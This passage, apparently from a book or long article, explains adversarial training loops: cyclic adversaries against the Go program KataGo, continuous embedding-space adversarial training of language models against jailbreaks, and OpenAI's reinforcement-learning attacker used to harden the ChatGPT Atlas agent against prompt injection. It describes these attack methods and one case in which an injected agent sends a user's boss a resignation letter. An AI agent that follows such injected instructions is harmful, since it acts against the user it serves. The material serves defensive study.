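The new cyclic adversary is the fairest test of the loop, because Tseng and colleagues trained it without any of the adversaries or victims from the intermediate rounds. They started from an early version of the 2023 adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic trap. The new adversary still learned another version of the trap, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim.

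The loop did provide some protection. With 4,096 visits, the nine-round victim lost only 4% of its games to this adversary, whereas the undefended KataGo had lost 97% to the original one. The adversary had also stopped improving by then. But more search is not a reliable defence either, because the ninth adversary won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits, after training that used 26% as much computation as the victim's.

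The victim could handle every old attack and still be open to the next one, as in the theorem about a refit rule that accepts any separator. Tseng and colleagues found that all the adversaries in the loop used a ring of stones but varied its size, its position and the stones inside it. People find these versions about equally easy to deal with, but the victim seems to have learned them more or less one at a time.

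If the victim has to be trained against every version of an attack, the defender needs a great many attacks, and finding them takes most of the computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims. The finding that a new attack takes less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim is consistent with this, because that percentage presumably counts all the ordinary self-play that made KataGo strong, while the factor of 18 covers only the nine rounds. Defending against a known attack takes little computation, and Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a robust program. They suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks.

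Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and a ring of stones can be too large to recognise that way. They trained a program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games to a cyclic adversary at 65,536 visits. They now suspect the self-play training, because a program that only plays against copies of itself may never have to learn about positions it always misjudges.

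### Language models and changes of wording

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt whose wording gets the model to comply anyway. As with spam, the attacker can choose any wording that still makes the request.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) splits the usual training objective into two losses. The adversarial loss falls as the model learns to give harmless replies to the worst jailbreak prompts, and the utility loss keeps the model useful on ordinary prompts. The balance between the two losses resembles the balance between robust and clean accuracy for image classifiers.

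Finding those worst prompts takes the most computation. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 of them. There are then 10¹⁰⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt, and an attack has to search through them without being able to move gradually from one token to the next.

Continuous adversarial training avoids this search. A language model replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers it has learned for that token, before processing it. A prompt therefore becomes a series of points in a space where distances and slopes can be computed, as they can for images. The defender can put an ε-ball around these points, use PGD to find a harmful shift within it without having to produce any text, and train the model to reply harmlessly to the shifted prompt.

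*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) contrasts this with a method that takes less computation, in which developers generate a fixed collection of jailbreaks and train the model on it. That amounts to a single round of the loop, because the attacks aren't updated as the model changes. With continuous attacks, the defender can compute new ones for every training step, as Mądry and colleagues did for images.

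The ball in embedding space is a poor approximation of changes in wording. Most points in the ball are not the embedding of any token, so the model has to resist inputs that nobody can type. The ball may also contain no other wording. If "car" has the embedding (1, 0) and "vehicle" has (0.8, 0.6), they are 0.63 apart, so a ball of radius 0.3 around "car" does not include "vehicle". A jailbreak that makes the prompt longer lies outside any ball that keeps the number of tokens fixed.

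This training can protect a model against real jailbreaks only if the model's behaviour generalises well beyond the ball of shifted embeddings used in training. Testing that requires running attacks written in real text on the finished model, because a low loss on shifted embeddings doesn't show that the behaviour generalises that far.

If a model's weights are public, an attacker who runs it can also alter its embeddings directly. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* cites earlier work that used such attacks to undermine safety training. But this attacker has no reason to keep the changes within the defender's ε.

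### OpenAI's loop against prompt injection

Companies now also use language models as agents that read web pages and emails and carry out tasks for a user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. The permitted set is any text that could appear in an email or on a web page.

OpenAI released a browser with such an agent, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, said that OpenAI had tested the agent extensively and rewarded the model during training for ignoring malicious instructions (Fortune, 2025). He also called prompt injection an unsolved problem.

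Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described repeated adversarial training of the Atlas agent. The attacker is another language model, which OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks. It proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. The attacker can revise the injection several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently succeed and releases the new version. Everything known about the results comes from OpenAI.

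Reinforcement learning suits this task because an attack may need many steps to succeed and provides no gradient to follow along the way. OpenAI reports that its attacker could get the agent to carry out harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI reported that its defences at launch failed against attacks found later. Its automated attacker discovered a new class of successful injections, including strategies that neither the company's human testers nor outside reports had identified. This discovery prompted the December update. A company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, so this part of the disclosure is fairly credible.

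There is much less evidence that the update worked. OpenAI says that the retrained agent is more resistant, but it published no success rates for attacks before or after the change. It also did not report a test like the one in Go, where a new attacker was trained from a different starting point against the finished agent. OpenAI argues that access to the agent's private reasoning gives its attacker an advantage over outsiders. That should help it find more attacks, but the nine-round Go victim had also trained against strong adversaries, and a new one still learned to beat it.

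OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). Fortune also reported a warning from Brave, a rival browser company, that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable. OpenAI also uses the attacks it finds to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, give it narrow tasks, and check each confirmation request before letting it send an email or make a purchase. These precautions can limit the damage even when an injection gets past the model.
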